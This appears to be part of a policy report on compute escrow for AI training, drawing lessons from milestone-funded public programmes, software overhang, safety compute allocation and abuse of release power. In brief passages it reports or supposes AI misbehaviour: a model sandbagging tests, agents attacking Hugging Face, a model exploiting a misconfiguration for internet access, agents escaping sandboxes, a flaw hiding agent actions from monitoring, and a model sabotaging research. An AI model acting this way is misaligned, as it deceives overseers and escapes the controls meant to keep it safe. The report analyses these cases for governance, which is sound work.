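These sums depend on how much the developer gains by finishing sooner. If finishing two months sooner is worth $500 million, 15 days are worth about $125 million. Skipping the follow-up would then gain the developer $185 million in total, and only a penalty above $617 million would make the coached developer wait. The choice also works only if the developer knows that its result is misleading. If the model sandbagged without the developer's knowledge, the developer would skip the follow-up in good faith.

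## Milestone payments in public programmes

A government rarely profits from selling the roads or rockets it pays for, so it has less reason than an investor to keep paying after a failure. Public programmes also have auditors who publish their findings. The programmes below show what happens when large sums depend on milestones, though none of them concerns AI safety.

| Programme | Sum | What releases the money | Who decides |
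|---|---|---|---|
| EU Recovery and Resilience Facility | €573 billion in grants and loans | Reforms and investments in each country's plan | The European Commission, after a committee of member states gives its opinion |
| NASA's Commercial Orbital Transportation Services | $500 million at first | Fundraising, design reviews, tests and flights | NASA |
| Intel's award under the US CHIPS Act | About $7.9 billion | Construction and production, until August 2025 | The US Department of Commerce |
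| Reactor decommissioning funds | Hundreds of millions of dollars per reactor | Dismantling after the reactor closes | The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission |
| Mine reclamation bonds | $3 billion held by one federal bureau in 2017 | Restoring the land | The bureau that manages the land |

In the first three programmes, the funder pays in stages and decides itself whether each milestone has been met. Only the reactor funds and mining bonds secure money in advance.

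### The European recovery fund

The European Union created the Recovery and Resilience Facility in February 2021 to help member states recover from the pandemic. Each country agreed a plan with the European Commission, the EU's executive body. Every reform or investment in a plan has at least one milestone, such as a new law, or numerical target, such as a length of motorway. Apart from some advance payments, the EU pays countries for meeting these milestones and targets, regardless of their actual costs. By August 2025 the plans contained 6,985 milestones and targets, according to the European Commission's report *on the implementation of the Recovery and Resilience Facility* (2025).

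If a country misses a few milestones, the Commission can suspend the part of the instalment linked to them and pay the rest. The country then has six months to meet those milestones before it loses the suspended part for good.

By August 2025 the European Commission had suspended money for only 21 milestones and targets, or 0.8 percent of those it had assessed. In the cases it had closed, it eventually paid €1.07 billion of the €1.09 billion it had suspended. The Commission explains that countries in difficulty prefer to postpone a payment request or revise their plan, so the low suspension rate may not mean that countries nearly always delivered. Countries had submitted 82 revisions, and the Council of the EU, which represents the same national governments, had adopted all 79 that the Commission had finished assessing. Some revisions responded to inflation, natural disasters or a new EU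 energy programme.

After 31 August 2026, countries could no longer revise their plans or take any action to release a suspended payment, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pandemic recovery enters final stretch as clock ticking on payments* (2026). In November, the Commission gave its preliminary assessment of Romania's last payment request, for about €6 billion. It accepted 95 kilometres of new motorway, among other things, but found that Romania had not fully met 23 of 104 milestones and targets, according to The Brussels Times' *Romania faces cuts to €6 billion EU payment under Recovery Facility* (2026).

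Other countries did much better. Sweden met all its milestones and Croatia missed 3 of 153, two of them for a "robotaxi" service, according to The Brussels Times' *EU offers €2.67b to Croatia but questions linger over unmet milestones* (2026). Romania may also have submitted unfinished work because it had no later chance to submit it. Even so, its result suggests that the low suspension rate in earlier years was due in good part to postponement and revision.

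In *The Recovery and Resilience Facility's performance monitoring framework* (2023), the European Court of Auditors, the EU's external auditor, compared the plans of five countries and found that they set very different last milestones for similar work. For training, one required only that somebody develop a course, while others counted the people who enrolled, completed the course or earned a certificate. For about 5 percent of the 740 measures in these plans, meeting the last milestone would not show that the country had completed the work. The share was 16 percent in France, where the last milestone for one forestry measure was the area of forest for which the state had committed a grant.

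Most milestones counted outputs, such as renovated buildings, rather than results, such as lower energy use. The Commission had advised countries to measure inputs or, preferably, outputs, and to avoid milestones beyond their control. This protects countries from losing money through bad luck, but it also lets them meet every milestone without achieving the programme's purpose. Two years later, the European Court of Auditors (2025) concluded that the fund was not a performance-based instrument.

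Some milestones were also vague because their terms were split between two documents. A Greek milestone legally required the launch of a training programme with at least 100 civil servants enrolled. A separate agreement on evidence called for proof that the training and certification were complete. Under its published method, the Commission does not count the second document when deciding whether a country has met a milestone, so the easier condition applies. An escrow contract could avoid this by making the test procedure part of the milestone.

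The auditors also check a sample of payments each year. They found that 6 of 28 grant payments broke the rules in 2024, according to eucrim's *ECA Report for 2024 Financial Year*, and 9 of 37 in 2025, according to dpa-AFX's *Fehlerquote bei EU-Geldern bleibt hoch* (2026). Some of these payments involved missed milestones and others faults such as breaches of procurement law, so the figures do not measure the rate of wrong verdicts. According to the Commission's *Internal control and financial management*, the Commission's checks confirmed every milestone and target it paid for in 2025.

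Tony Murphy, the auditors' president, complained that countries were making their plans less ambitious so that the money could be paid. In Luxembourg, a telemedicine application planned for all residents served only a small group, and the Council approved the change. Some countries narrowed their commitments only after they had asked for payment, according to CaleaEuropeană.ro's *Curtea de Conturi Europeană cere UE să își facă temele* (2026). In the $1 billion training example, the equivalent would be for the developer to submit its evidence on day 135, see that the evidence would fail, and persuade the funder to change the test before day 150.

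An escrow could usefully copy one of the programme's powers. If a country meets a milestone and later undoes the work, the Commission can reverse its verdict and take the money out of future payments. It first did this in July 2025, when it suspended €626.6 million for Spain and gave the country six months to restore what it had undone. A developer could pass a gate with a safeguard in place and then switch it off to save computing costs. The holder could deduct a penalty from the next tranche, but only if there is one. By August 2025 the Commission had paid out over 55 percent of the fund for 37 percent of the milestones and targets, partly because of the advance payments, so it had less left to withhold for the rest.

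### NASA's commercial cargo programme

In August 2006 NASA chose SpaceX and Rocketplane Kistler to share $500 million for developing spacecraft that could carry cargo to the International Space Station. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in 2009 that NASA had set a fixed price for each milestone and paid only after the company had completed it. If the work cost more than expected, the company had to pay the difference.

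Rocketplane Kistler's share was $207 million, and it had promised to match that with private money, according to *Orbital To Pull Out of Rocketplane Kistler's COTS Team*. It soon lost its partner Orbital Sciences and about $10 million that Orbital had pledged. In May 2007 it missed its fourth milestone, a second round of private fundraising. It also missed the fifth, a detailed design review of its pressurised cargo module, as FlightGlobal reported.

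NASA gave formal notice in September and ended the agreement on 18 October. The company appealed within a day, but NASA offered the remaining $174.7 million in a new competition, according to Satellite Today (2007). It had therefore paid Rocketplane Kistler only about $32 million, or 16 percent of its share. Orbital, the partner that had pulled out, later joined the programme in its own right.

By the end of September 2008, NASA had spent $290.1 million on its Commercial Orbital Transportation Services programme, with 95 percent of the project funding going to milestone payments. SpaceX and Orbital both ran late, and *Commercial Launch Vehicles* (Chaplain, 2011), a GAO testimony, describes NASA's measures to manage delays and risks. By 2014, both companies were flying cargo to the International Space Station (Cowing, 2014, *NASA Release Final Commercial Orbital Transportation Services Report*).

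This is the clearest case of a funder enforcing a milestone, but enforcement was unusually easy here. NASA had spent little on Rocketplane Kistler, so it was in a similar position to the funder on day 25 of the training example. It still had SpaceX, and it could offer the money to someone else. The missed fundraising milestone was also easy to judge, because a company either has the money or does not. We can't tell from this case whether NASA would have stopped paying a company that had built most of a rocket and then failed a difficult safety review. NASA was patient when SpaceX and Orbital ran late, which suggests that it treated lateness more leniently than a lack of money.

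Even in this easy case, NASA took five months to act after the company missed the milestone. NASA's programme manager, Alan Lindenmoyer, said the agency had spent the last year trying to give the company every opportunity to succeed, according to *Time Runs out for RpK; New COTS Competition Starts Immediately*.

### Intel's CHIPS Act award

The CHIPS Act of 2022 provides federal money for making semiconductors in the United States. In November 2024 the Commerce Department awarded Intel about $7.9 billion for several projects, which it would pay as Intel built factories and brought them into production. Intel had received $2.2 billion by August 2025, when the government decided it wanted shares in the company.

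The two sides signed the share agreement on 22 August and completed it five days later. According to Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025), the Commerce Department removed the project milestones and paid the remaining $5.695 billion at once. It also dropped its claim to a share of the projects' cash flow above certain levels and most of its rules on Intel's workforce. In return it received about 275 million shares and a right to buy more under certain conditions.

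Intel had to certify that it had already spent at least $7.865 billion on eligible costs. Spending is an input in the European auditors' terms, and requiring it is a weaker condition than requiring a working factory, because a company can spend the money and still finish late or not at all. The filing does not show which of the old milestones Intel had met.

Some restrictions survived. For example, Intel may not use the money for dividends or share buybacks, or expand chip production in certain foreign countries, and it may have to repay some or all of the award if it breaks these rules. The surviving restrictions are all prohibitions that the government could keep without giving anything up, whereas the milestones were an obstacle to a deal that both sides wanted.

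Amazon paid OpenAI early under an option in their contract, but the Commerce Department and Intel had to rewrite theirs. They did so only nine months after signing it and needed no outside body's consent. The government also became a shareholder, so it now gains when Intel's shares rise. A public funder of AI training could change its purpose in the same way, perhaps after an election or because it feared falling behind another country.

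Under the same deal, Intel placed another 159 million shares in escrow. The escrow agent releases them to the government as the government pays Intel $3.2 billion for a separate military programme called Secure Enclave, at a rate of roughly one share for every $20. The agent needs to know only how much the government has paid, which a bank statement can prove.

### Money set aside for future harm

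A closed nuclear reactor earns nothing, but its owner still has to dismantle it and remove the radioactive material. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) therefore requires American owners to show, while a reactor is running, that they will have the money to do this. Most pay into a trust fund that is separate from their other assets, and they generally cannot withdraw the money for other purposes.

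The NRC sets the minimum sum using a formula based on the type of reactor and how much electricity it can generate. The formula's cost estimates come from two studies published in 1978 and 1980, and the NRC adjusts the estimates each year for the prices of labour, energy and waste disposal. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2012) compared the formula with detailed estimates for 12 reactors. The formula covered 84 to 103 percent of the detailed estimate for seven of them, but only 57 to 76 percent for the other five.

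If the formula requires $500 million and covers 57 percent of the cost, the full cost is $877 million, and an owner that has saved only the required amount is $377 million short. The NRC had described the formula as covering the "bulk" of the cost without defining the word. According to GAO, the NRC explained in 2014 that "bulk" meant the low end of the range. Owners must submit a more detailed estimate about five years before a reactor closes, which leaves them only a small part of the reactor's working life to make up a shortfall.

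In 2009 the NRC found that the funds for 27 of the country's 104 reactors were below even the formula's minimum, by more than $2.4 billion in total, partly because financial markets had fallen. The NRC expects owners to correct such shortfalls within two or five years, depending on the type of owner. GAO had also recommended that the NRC set criteria for acting against owners who save too slowly. According to GAO, the NRC replied that it already had a framework for this and did not adopt the recommendation.

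Mining companies on federal land have to guarantee the cost of restoring it. The Bureau of Land Management, which oversees much of this land, sets each guarantee at what it would pay a contractor to do the work, according to GAO. This is sensible because the bureau will need a contractor if the company disappears. In November 2007, the bureau held about $982 million in guarantees for 1,463 mining operations. GAO's *Hardrock Mining* reports that, by the bureau's own count, 52 of these operations, or fewer than 4 percent, were short by a total of $28 million. A later GAO review found 57 operations short by about $24 million.

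Those counts depend on the quality of the cost estimates, and an earlier GAO survey found operations with outdated estimates or none. The survey also identified 48 operations that had stopped work without restoring the land. GAO reported that in 2018 the Forest Service, another federal landowner, could not tell whether its $251 million in guarantees was enough, because the information was in more than 500 paper files in 14 states.

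The form of the guarantee matters as well as the amount. Some companies had offered corporate guarantees, which are promises to pay backed by a company's finances rather than by cash. A letter from the Idaho Conservation League (2019) quotes a GAO finding that some guarantors in Nevada went bankrupt and could not pay everything they had promised. An AI developer's promise to forfeit $400 million would have the same weakness if no cash backed it. The reactor rules also forbid a trust fund from investing in companies that own reactors, because one bad event could hurt both the owner and its fund. A deposit of a developer's own shares would carry the same risk.

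These programmes estimate the cost of jobs that have been done before, such as dismantling reactors and restoring mines, yet the official estimates were sometimes far too low. An escrow deposit could cover similarly familiar tasks after a serious breach, such as an outside investigation or the repair of computers that a model had broken into. Nobody could use this method to estimate the cost of a catastrophe that has never happened. A deposit meant only to deter a breach avoids this problem because its size depends on what the developer would gain from the breach, but the parties would have to update their estimate of that gain at each gate.

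### What carries over to AI training

An inspector can check Romania's new motorway by driving along it, but a verifier has to judge a model from a sample of its behaviour, and the model may behave differently if it detects that it is being tested.

The rockets fall in between. NASA paid for demonstration flights to the station, which were very close to the service it wanted. But one successful flight shows only that a rocket can work. At 95 percent confidence, it rules out only success rates below 5 percent. Orbital lost a cargo rocket in October 2014 and SpaceX lost one in June 2015, after both companies had completed NASA's programme. NASA had to infer the rockets' reliability, much as a verifier would have to infer a model's safety. However, NASA could accept learning about reliability from failures, because the rockets carried supplies and no crew. A funder cannot plan to learn about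 catastrophic AI risks by waiting for failures.

Results such as safety are hard to observe, so the parties to an escrow will be tempted to use outputs instead. The training targets in the European plans show how much this choice matters. The right-hand column gives invented equivalents for an AI developer.

| Final target for a training measure | Equivalent for an AI safeguard |
|---|---|
| Somebody has developed a course | The developer has written a test plan |
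| People have enrolled | Outside testers have started work |
| People have completed the course | The testers have finished and reported |
| People have earned a certificate | A second team of testers cannot get past the safeguard |

The verifier could confirm the first three from records, with little room for dispute. A developer could meet all three with a safeguard that the testers had easily defeated. Only the fourth milestone provides evidence about the safeguard, and its result depends on the second team's skill and the time it has. The Commission's advice to avoid milestones beyond the recipient's control would favour the first three. For AI safety, the developer should probably bear more of that risk, because other people will be harmed if the safeguard fails.

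The lessons about changing milestones apply more directly. European governments approved easier targets for one another, and the Commerce Department gave up its milestones when it wanted something else. Both cases support giving the verifier a veto over changes. The contract could also forbid relaxing a milestone once the developer has submitted its evidence. The EU's final deadline suggests such a freeze can work, at least when everyone has known the date for years.

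An escrow would also benefit from an equivalent of the European Court of Auditors. A body that had no part in the original verdict could re-examine a sample of certificates after the holder had paid. It could not stop that tranche, but it could identify a lenient verifier before the next gate and, if the contract allowed, reverse the verdict.

The EU's timetable would be too slow for AI training. Countries had to submit their final requests by 30 September 2026, and the Commission planned to finish its preliminary assessments by 20 November and decide on payment towards the end of December, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's €573b recovery fund nears completion as final requests submitted* (2026). Even the 51 days to the preliminary assessment would cost the developer in the training example $204 million in idle chips. The six months that countries get to correct a failure would cost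 about $720 million, more than the $400 million still locked at the last gate.

Disputed cases take even longer. Romania submitted one request in December 2023, and the Commission suspended part of it in May 2025. Ernst reports in *EC withholds EUR 459 mln under Romania's third Resilience Facility disbursement request* that the Commission paid €351 million and withheld €459 million after Romania sent further evidence in November 2025. A developer could complete the 250-day training run and release the model in the 17 months between the request and the suspension.

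A country waiting for a milestone payment can often continue its projects with its own or borrowed money. A developer with idle chips has much less time to correct a failure and a stronger reason to press for an easier test.

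## Effects on pace, competition and power

A developer that fails a gate must wait for its next tranche, but its researchers can keep looking for better ways to train models. When the money arrives, the same chips may produce a more capable model than they would have on the original date. An escrow that restrains one training run could therefore affect the pace of AI progress in ways its designers did not want. The escrow also affects the developer's competitors and gives power to whoever controls the release.

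### Software overhang

If training runs wait while software progress continues, unused improvements build up, which Lifland calls a "software overhang". He expects sudden bursts of progress when the runs go ahead. In the meantime, China could steal the new methods, or they could spread to other developers. Lifland has medium confidence in his overall argument.

The size of the jump depends on how quickly methods improve. Suppose that each year developers need a third as much compute as the year before to reach the same capability. After a six-month delay, a given amount of compute achieves what √3, or about 1.7, times as much would have achieved before the delay. If they need a sixth as much each year, the factor is √6, or about 2.4.

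In the $1 billion example, the full run takes 7.2 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and the last tranche pays for 2.9 × 10<sup>26</sup> of them. If the developer failed on day 150 and waited six months, that tranche would be equivalent to 5.0 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations at the threefold rate, or 7.1 × 10<sup>26</sup> at the sixfold rate. The finished model would match one from an uninterrupted run 29 or 58 percent larger. This assumes that the new methods work on a half-trained model, and some would not. But at the sixfold rate, the developer could almost repeat the whole run from scratch with the last tranche alone.

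Both rates are illustrative, and the true rate is uncertain. Fist, Khan and colleagues point out in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that people outside the leading companies poorly understand how better data, better algorithms, more reinforcement learning and larger models each contribute to progress. The rate may also rise as AI systems do more of the research. The difference between the two rates matters for long delays, since six months at the sixfold rate brings as much improvement as nearly ten months at the threefold rate. Short delays have a modest effect at either rate. A 30-day wait would make the last tranche worth 9 to 16 percent more.

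Even with an overhang, the delay slows the developer down, because without the delay it would have had its finished model sooner and still had the same new methods six months later. The next model could, however, improve so much in one step that the verifier would have no chance to test the stages in between. A safety case based on the old methods might not hold for the new ones. The contract could require fresh evidence after a long wait, or reduce the tranche to offset the improvement. In the example, 80 million chip-hours would become 46 million at the threefold rate or 33 million at the sixfold rate, so the parties would have to agree on which rate was more accurate.

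Lifland proposes slowing software progress as well, preferably by capping the compute used for AI research. AI Futures Project suggests another limit, which would let developers use an AI in their research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. People could still come up with new ideas under either limit. The group concedes that even during a complete pause in training, researchers would keep finding more efficient ways to run existing models, and companies might generate training data in advance.

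OpenAI's experience in August suggests that holding back a large run does little to slow other research. Fortune (2026), citing the company's own figures, reports that the number of experiments per researcher reached a record in mid-August, while the company's largest planned run was on hold. The median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day to run AI agents, and researchers at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. Some of the experiments may have concerned safety, and more experiments do not necessarily produce better methods. But an escrow that locked only the large run's budget would not have limited any of this work.

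The AI Futures Project expects a permanent cap on research compute to add most of the extra time while models are still relatively weak. The group would rather have that time later, when the danger is greater and AI systems can help with safety research. A late escrow gate could add time then, but only if the developer's other research were also capped while it waited.

### Stopping and restarting in 2026

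OpenAI stopped and restarted training twice in 2026, which shows that a developer can interrupt frontier work without losing it. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. It also paused some other research that let models run code or use the internet, and decided case by case what could resume. Safety and alignment work moved to the more secure systems first, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). OpenAI restarted its large frontier run on 28 August.

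The second pause began in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the pause covered reinforcement learning and the internal use of frontier models. It probably slowed research more than the August hold did, because staff could not use the strongest models. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws in software the company used and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed on 1 October.

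Scripps News reported that Anthropic decided in November to move the early training of its next model to January. This is weaker evidence, because postponing a run is easier than interrupting one.

None of these pauses was long enough to test the overhang argument properly. At the two illustrative rates, two weeks of better methods would add only 4 to 7 percent to the value of the compute. Smaller training runs also continued during the August hold. OpenAI described the security work as bringing "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no figure for the pause itself.

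New safeguards that use compute throughout a run may slow a developer more than a short pause. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring used about 20 percent as much compute as the model activity it monitored. If running the model accounted for half the compute in the 250-day example, monitoring at that rate would add about 25 days to the run, compared with 14 for a two-week pause.

The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research had separately found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the two groups it had patched all the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. In an escrow, the verifier should check such repairs before signing the certificate.

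### Where the delayed compute goes

While the developer waits, its chips can sit idle, serve customers or run safety research. Idle chips cost money without making anyone safer. Gan uses an economic model to ask whether extra compute for safety research should come from customers or from capability research.

The model covers one developer in the AI Futures Project's illustrative 18-month scenario, from automated programming to AI that outperforms the best human experts. The developer spends 50 percent of its compute on capability research, 5 percent on safety research and 45 percent on customers, and its total compute doubles every six months. A regulator then changes these shares to make a permanent loss of control over AI as unlikely as possible. The regulator can reduce the services customers would have received over the 18 months by at most 11.5 percent, and can delay any level of capability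 by at most 12 months. The limit on delay represents the risk that a rival could overtake the developer.

Taking a percentage point of compute from capability research removes 25 percent more danger than taking it from customers, because safety researchers get more time before each new capability arrives. Taking compute from customers causes no delay, but each point taken from capability research delays the end of the period by about three days. Customers then wait longer for better models and for the chips that capability research will no longer need. If customers can use more than 63.5 percent of the developer's compute after the period ends, taking compute from them removes more danger for each unit of service they lose. Below that level, slowing capability research does better.

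The table shows Gan's results when customers supply all the extra safety compute and capability research keeps its 50 percent.

| Rule | Safety research | Customers | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 5% | 45% | 75% |
| Constant shares | 14.8% | 35.2% | 58% |
| One change of shares | 25.8%, then 5% | 24.2%, then 45% | 52% |
| Twelve stages | Over a third at first, falling to 5% | Under a sixth at first, rising to 45% | 51% |

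If the chance at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75, the twelve-stage rule reduces it to 14 percent. Safety work is most effective early because what researchers learn reduces all the later danger. Customers also give up less at the start, when models are weaker and the developer has fewer chips. In Gan's tests, cutting capability research as well improved on the 51 percent by less than one percentage point.

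These results depend heavily on the inputs. The 75 percent comes from the AI Futures Project's scenario, and Gan set the effectiveness of safety research so that a 12-month pause at the start would reduce the 75 percent to that scenario's 40 percent. The fall to 51 percent follows from those guesses and does not confirm them. The model also assumes that the danger ends once AI outperforms the best experts. In one variation where the danger continues, constant shares chosen in advance left the chance of catastrophe at 99 percent.

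Who should give up compute also depends on how much of it capability research uses. If the share is above 64 percent, slowing research is the better source of compute, however many chips customers could use. Gan argues that this probably describes Anthropic, because only a small share of its compute spending goes to paying customers. But the rest includes free users and the company's own use of its models, so the research share could still be below 64 percent. If the value customers place on extra compute falls off faster than Gan assumes, customers lose more when compute is taken from them, and the case for slowing research is stronger.

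Slower research can also be the worse choice for safety. If safety research were only a tenth as effective as Gan assumes, a developer that slowed down would spend longer with each dangerous model and learn little in the meantime. Taking the compute from customers instead would then remove more danger. If unused compute piles up during a complete pause, however, the developer passes through the dangerous levels faster afterwards. Gan points out that an early pause can therefore reduce the danger even if nobody learns anything during it, contrary to the usual worry about an overhang.

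An escrow contract could use the result for a single change in compute shares by tying that change to one gate. The developer would devote about a quarter of its compute to safety until it passed the gate, and much less afterwards. But this depends on safety research not becoming much more productive as models improve. In Gan's model, its productivity would have to more than triple over the period before concentrating the work later could be better. The AI Futures Project expects advanced AI systems to make late safety work more valuable, so it and Gan disagree about when the safety share should be highest.

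Gan assumes a regulator that can see every use of compute and enforce any split, and a developer with no aims of its own. A real escrow would depend on an audit to separate safety research from capability research. Gan also finds that uncertainty about how far safety work advances capabilities harms a fixed rule more than uncertainty about how productive the safety work is. The parties would therefore do well to measure the first effect before they fix a share for the whole contract.

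### New companies and firms that fund themselves

An escrow is hardest on developers that need outside funding. A 30-day wait in the example costs $120 million, which is less than one day of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. A new company that had raised $1 billion for its first large model might have to raise the $120 million from new investors, who would ask why it had failed the gate.

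Verification also takes a larger share of a small developer's budget. The $5 million fee in the example would be 5 percent of a $100 million run. If the largest developers can pay for their own training and stay out, an escrow could widen their lead without making the most capable models safer.

Fewer competitors could still reduce one danger. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns of the "unilateralist's curse", in which the least cautious of several developers determines the outcome for everyone. It cites a 2020 survey by the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute that found 72 research programmes on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries. People who dismissed safety concerns ran several of them. But a financial hurdle excludes developers that lack cash, who are not necessarily the reckless ones.

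New companies that accepted escrow would gain some protection in return, because an investor that ran out of money could not leave them with a half-trained model. A good record with an independent verifier might also reassure customers who would otherwise choose a better-known company.

Basing the verification fee on the size of the run and exempting small runs could make the burden fairer. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) recommends a similar exemption for small-scale compute in any regulation that works through chips. A shared fund could cover the cost of waiting when the verifier is late through no fault of the developer. But the main remedy is to make every developer above a certain size, including those that fund themselves, lock up money or chip-hours. That would need a law or an agreement among the developers, because the richest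 have little reason to join alone.

### Rivals abroad

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* notes that critics of AI regulation, including the Trump administration, already cite the risk of losing ground to competitors. They could raise the same objection to an escrow. If each of the three later gates added 30 days to the example run, the developer would finish 90 days late. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead over China in raw capabilities at about four to eight months, so a 90-day delay across the whole industry could use up between three eighths and three quarters of that lead.

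The group thinks this simple subtraction exaggerates the loss. Chinese developers make much of their progress by training on the outputs of American models and using algorithms that Americans discovered. If American progress stopped, they would have less to copy, and the group estimates that they would take about a year to catch up. That estimate is uncertain and comes from people who favour slowing down. It also assumes that all the leading American companies slow down. If an escrow delayed only one company, it would mainly lose ground to its American competitors, and Chinese developers could continue to copy the others.

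The AI Futures Project also replies that China might choose to slow down too, because it has its own reasons to want safe AI. If China did not, the United States could speed up again before it lost the lead. The project also argues that American companies are currently so poorly protected against foreign governments that racing ahead might give China the most advanced models soon after they are finished.

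Nobody can yet know whether China would slow down, but protection against theft could be a useful milestone. The next tranche could depend on the developer securing its weights against a well-equipped intelligence service. Using a delay to improve this security might increase the lead that remains after a theft. The software overhang somewhat weakens the argument about theft, since unused training methods are also worth stealing and would need the same protection.

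It is difficult to write an option to speed up again into an escrow contract. The parties could allow early release if a foreign rival was about to overtake, but a developer that could invoke this exception itself could easily escape the lock. A public body would have to decide, using intelligence that the developer and the verifier might not be allowed to see. Developers could also avoid the lock by training in another country. Sastry and colleagues list this kind of evasion among the problems with governing AI through compute, as well as the risk that rival countries build separate supply chains.

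### Tests for a policy that may prove unnecessary

Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, are unsure whether slowing AI would do more good than harm. They see evidence of rapid progress towards fully automated AI research, but less evidence that automation would greatly speed up capability gains or create severe risks. They also worry that governments would regulate badly. Doing nothing is also risky, because a political backlash could lead to crude measures such as broad bans on new data centres.

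If slowing down becomes necessary, Fist and colleagues would first define the point at which automated research is likely to pose severe risks. They would then give companies that passed it incentives to shift resources from the riskiest research to work that makes automation safer or spreads the benefits of existing AI. An escrow with safety milestones could provide those incentives. In the meantime, they want any policy to meet five criteria, which the table applies to compute escrow.

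| Criterion | How an escrow might do |
|---|---|
| Targets only development that could cause serious and irreversible harm | Well, if it exempts small runs and the gates cover only severe risks |
| Slows the spread of existing AI as little as possible, or speeds it up | Well, if a failed gate sends chips to customers, but badly if they sit idle |
| Costs little, or brings clear benefits, even if the feared risks never appear | Poorly, because developers would still pay for delays and false failures |
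| Does not systematically disadvantage more cautious companies and countries | Poorly, if only the cautious ones join |
| Does not create a new regulatory apparatus that is likely to be misused | Depends on who can withhold a tranche and on what grounds |

A trial would cost less than a full scheme. A developer could have a verifier check its milestones without putting its money in escrow. This would show how long verdicts took and how often they were wrong, but not how the developer would behave with $400 million at stake.

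### The power to withhold or release

Someone who can stop a training run at will can ask for things that have nothing to do with safety. A government might hold back a tranche until the developer agreed to military work, dropped a lawsuit or changed its model's answers about politics. A private holder might demand a higher fee, or delay one developer until a competitor in which it owned shares had finished. These cases are hypothetical, but the US government dropped Intel's milestones in exchange for shares, which shows how quickly the purpose of such money can change.

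An escrow holder may be able to win concessions just by threatening to delay a release. In the example, each idle day costs $4 million, so a developer that expected a six-month dispute would prefer any concession that cost it less than about $720 million. A holder that served several developers would have even more influence, because it could decide which of them finished first. It would also learn about their plans. Sastry and colleagues warn about both leaks of commercial secrets and the concentration of power.

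Discretion can help a favoured company too. A friendly government could approve a developer whose model had failed its tests, and the developer would have no reason to complain.

The AI Futures Project argues that uniform rules about compute are harder to misuse than judgements about the risk of each company. Suppose every developer must use 25 percent of its compute for safety research. If the escrow holder releases the budget of a company that used 20 percent but withholds the budget of one that used 35 percent, anyone who sees the audited figures can tell that something is wrong. Bias in an assessor's estimate of risk is hard to prove. A company could still bribe officials to ignore a breach of the compute rule, but the group thinks this would be easier to catch.

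Uniform rules can affect developers unequally. If every developer may use 5 percent of its compute to improve capabilities, one with a million chips can use 50,000 and one with 100,000 can use 5,000, so the larger company keeps its advantage. A rule that 70 percent of compute must serve outside customers would be hardest on a developer with few customers. A government could also set the percentages to help or hurt a particular company, or audit its opponents more often than its allies.

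Compliance with compute rules also gives the holder less information about whether a model is dangerous. A company could meet every required share while using a model that its own staff had caught trying to sabotage research. The AI Futures Project prefers risk assessments in principle because competent, independent assessors could respond to such a case. The parties to an escrow would have to decide whether they worried more about a dangerous model that met the compute rules or a hostile official with discretion.

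Publishing the criteria would help most if they were precise, because outsiders could then compare verdicts and notice if the standard changed when a new company arrived. Publishing a vague criterion such as "acceptable risk" would help little unless the verifier also published its reasons.

Deadlines prevent a holder or verifier from refusing a tranche by doing nothing. The 13-day appeal in the example would limit the cost of an unfair refusal to $52 million, far below the $720 million cost of a six-month dispute but still enough to extract a concession. An abusive verifier could refuse at each of the three gates, bringing the total cost to $156 million. The contract should therefore let the panel replace a verifier whose refusals it has overturned more than once.

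An appeal works only if the panel is independent of whoever is abusing the power and the escrow holder has to obey its decision. Parties other than the developer and the funder also need to be able to appeal, since both may welcome an improper release. A public safety body or another developer in the same scheme could be allowed to challenge a certificate before the money is released. Rivals might file weak challenges to slow each other down, so a challenger that loses could be made to pay the cost of the delay.

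Sastry and colleagues propose safeguards including periodic reviews of which technologies need control and limits on which risks justify controls in advance. They also discuss requiring several parties to approve risky training runs. If three of five signatories must approve a release, an abuser needs three of them either to release a tranche improperly or to block one unfairly. Requiring four approvals makes an improper release harder, but lets any two signatories stop a safe run. The signatories would also need to be independent, because five officials who answer to the same minister provide little more protection than one.
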